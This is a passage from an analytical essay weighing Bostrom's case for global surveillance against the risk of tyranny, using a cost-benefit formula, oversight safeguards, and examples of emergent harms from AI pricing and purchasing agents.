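Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He points out that states have caused some of the deadliest events in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state would have strong reasons to crush dissent and suppress any invention that threatened its position, and no rival could stop it. AI might also let it operate without staff who could refuse orders, as in the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe.

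This objection makes M larger in the formula. Suppose a disaster lasts ten years and a tyranny is equally bad for each year it lasts. If p is still 0.1 per cent, d is one half and C is ignored, the highest tolerable q falls as the tyranny gets longer.

| How long the tyranny lasts | M compared with H | Highest q at which monitoring pays | Equivalent to one abuse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Equal | 0.05% a year | 2,000 years |
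| 100 years | 10 times | 0.005% a year | 20,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 100 times | 0.0005% a year | 200,000 years |

If the tyranny were permanent, preventing a disaster from which the world could recover would justify almost no risk of abuse. But extinction is permanent too, and someone who thinks it twice as bad as endless tyranny should accept a q of up to 0.1 per cent, double the original figure. So the argument for the panopticon is weakest for disasters near Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold and strongest for those that would kill everyone.

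The possibility that surveillance becomes permanent also affects when to build it. A government that builds too early may create a system its citizens can never remove. Waiting a year prolongs the original risk by a year but leaves the government free to change its mind. Bostrom answers that waiting may also be irreversible, if the black ball arrives before the defences.

The formula also treats p as fixed, although surveillance might raise it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel isn't evidence that the effect is real, and the East German study measured lost trust and income, not violence. Bostrom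 estimates that doubling or halving the number of potential attackers would change the type 1 risk only modestly.

Tabarrok suggests that p might also increase because a world state, to keep its authority, would want weapons that nobody else had, and so might look for black balls. Bostrom himself mentions that if countries gave up their nuclear weapons, a global institution could keep an arsenal in case one of them tried to rearm.

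Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about how governments would use the argument. A threat is usually direct and imminent, but a risk can be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers justified by a risk have no obvious end. They fear that a "global security elite" would use those powers to serve itself while claiming to act for humanity. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that a remedy does more harm than good, and proposes deciding more democratically which risks justify which responses. Ćirković replies that Bostrom's measures are proportionate to the threat. They are as Bostrom's paper presents them, but a government would also have to estimate the threat honestly.

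### Narrower remedies

Bostrom recommends starting with more limited measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in some biological laboratories and track dangerous materials. They could also have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would take away some of laboratory workers' privacy at work, but wouldn't require anyone to wear a camera at home.

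Such measures also weaken the case for a panopticon. If they removed 80 per cent of the original risk, p would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the panopticon would then be worth its risks only if q were below 0.01 per cent a year.

Tabarrok would rely more on inventions that protect people, such as better vaccines and protective equipment, and thinks faster progress would produce them sooner. In the discussion below his essay, one reader objected that a type 1 black ball devastates civilisation by default, so ordinary protection must already have failed. Tabarrok answered that this makes surveillance necessary by definition. In practice, they disagree about whether any real technology would defeat every other defence, and neither could show that one would.

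Another reader pointed out that discovering a weapon and its antidote together does not make people safe, because an attacker may need to use the weapon only once, while the antidote has to reach everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because defenses would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

Ćirković's alternative is to map possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can recognise black balls before anyone draws them. He admits that the full map is far off. It might also help an attacker by showing which undiscovered weapons would be most dangerous.

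### Whether anyone can watch the watchers

In Bostrom's panopticon, AI systems and people monitor the officers. He also suggests sending each anonymised recording of suspicious activity to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. This would make it harder for an officer to pursue a personal enemy. But the citizens would see only what the software selected, so they could not tell whether it was also compiling a list of protesters.

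*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes AI monitors whose memories are wiped, which would leave less for a thief or blackmailer to find. But wiping the memories could also destroy the evidence an auditor needs to detect misuse of the system. A compromise would be to delete the recordings but keep a permanent log, which officials could not alter, of every search and alert.

Bostrom's most promising safeguard is to require several independent bodies to approve the system's operation, as in the secret-sharing scheme for the pharmacies. Suppose three bodies must agree, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of coming under the control of people who would abuse the system. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three being taken over in the same year is 0.0125 per cent. That is well below the 0.05 per cent limit for an abuse no worse than the harm, but not below the limit for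 a tyranny that lasts a century.

The weakness is the assumption that the three bodies are independent. A coup could capture all three at once, and even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of such a coup would by itself exceed every limit in the table. Putting the bodies in different countries would help, but a hostile or slow one could then block the system when the world needed it. Nielsen (2023) raises the idea of "provably beneficial surveillance". Cryptography could help prove that a system followed its rules, but not that the people who wrote them had good intentions.

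### Why the argument does not extend to shortages and price rises

Bostrom's argument rests mainly on preventing a catastrophe, so it does not by itself justify watching everyone to catch the harms that AI agents cause together. For example, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordinated pricing cost US renters about $1.3 billion a year. A monitor that prevented half of that would save $650 million. At Bostrom's price, a panopticon for 340 million Americans would cost nearly $48 billion, more than 70 times as much, before counting any risk of abuse.

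Bostrom's argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. That would not include a pharmacy ordering 130 packs instead of 100, which hardly anyone would condemn.

Bostrom thinks surveillance is usually unnecessary for type 2b. Ćirković suggests in a note that intrusive surveillance would work best against this type, since it would probably detect any prolonged or coordinated social process. Both could be right, because surveillance could work well and still be excessive. But the pharmacy agents were not coordinating, and a camera around a purchasing manager's neck would show nothing suspicious.

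AI agents weaken one of Bostrom's reasons. It depends on damage building up slowly enough for governments to act afterwards, but the Flash Crash took minutes. Harms that fast may justify monitoring a market in real time, though the monitoring would need to cover orders and prices, not people's homes.

An emergent harm could also be large enough to meet Bostrom's threshold. If AI agents managed most of the world's food supply and all began hoarding at once, the famine might kill more than 1.2 billion people, or 15 per cent of the world's population. There could then be a strong case for monitoring those agents, but it would depend on the likelihood of such a famine rather than of someone inventing a bomb that is easy to make.

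The formula applies to each kind of data added to a monitor's view, as well as to the view as a whole. A weekly total of medicine orders costs little to collect and would be little use to a tyrant, so it can be worth having even if the worst harm it prevents is 90 patients going without a pack. If the monitor also had patient counts and a few random checks, it would gain little from opening every prescription and nothing from recordings of patients' private lives.
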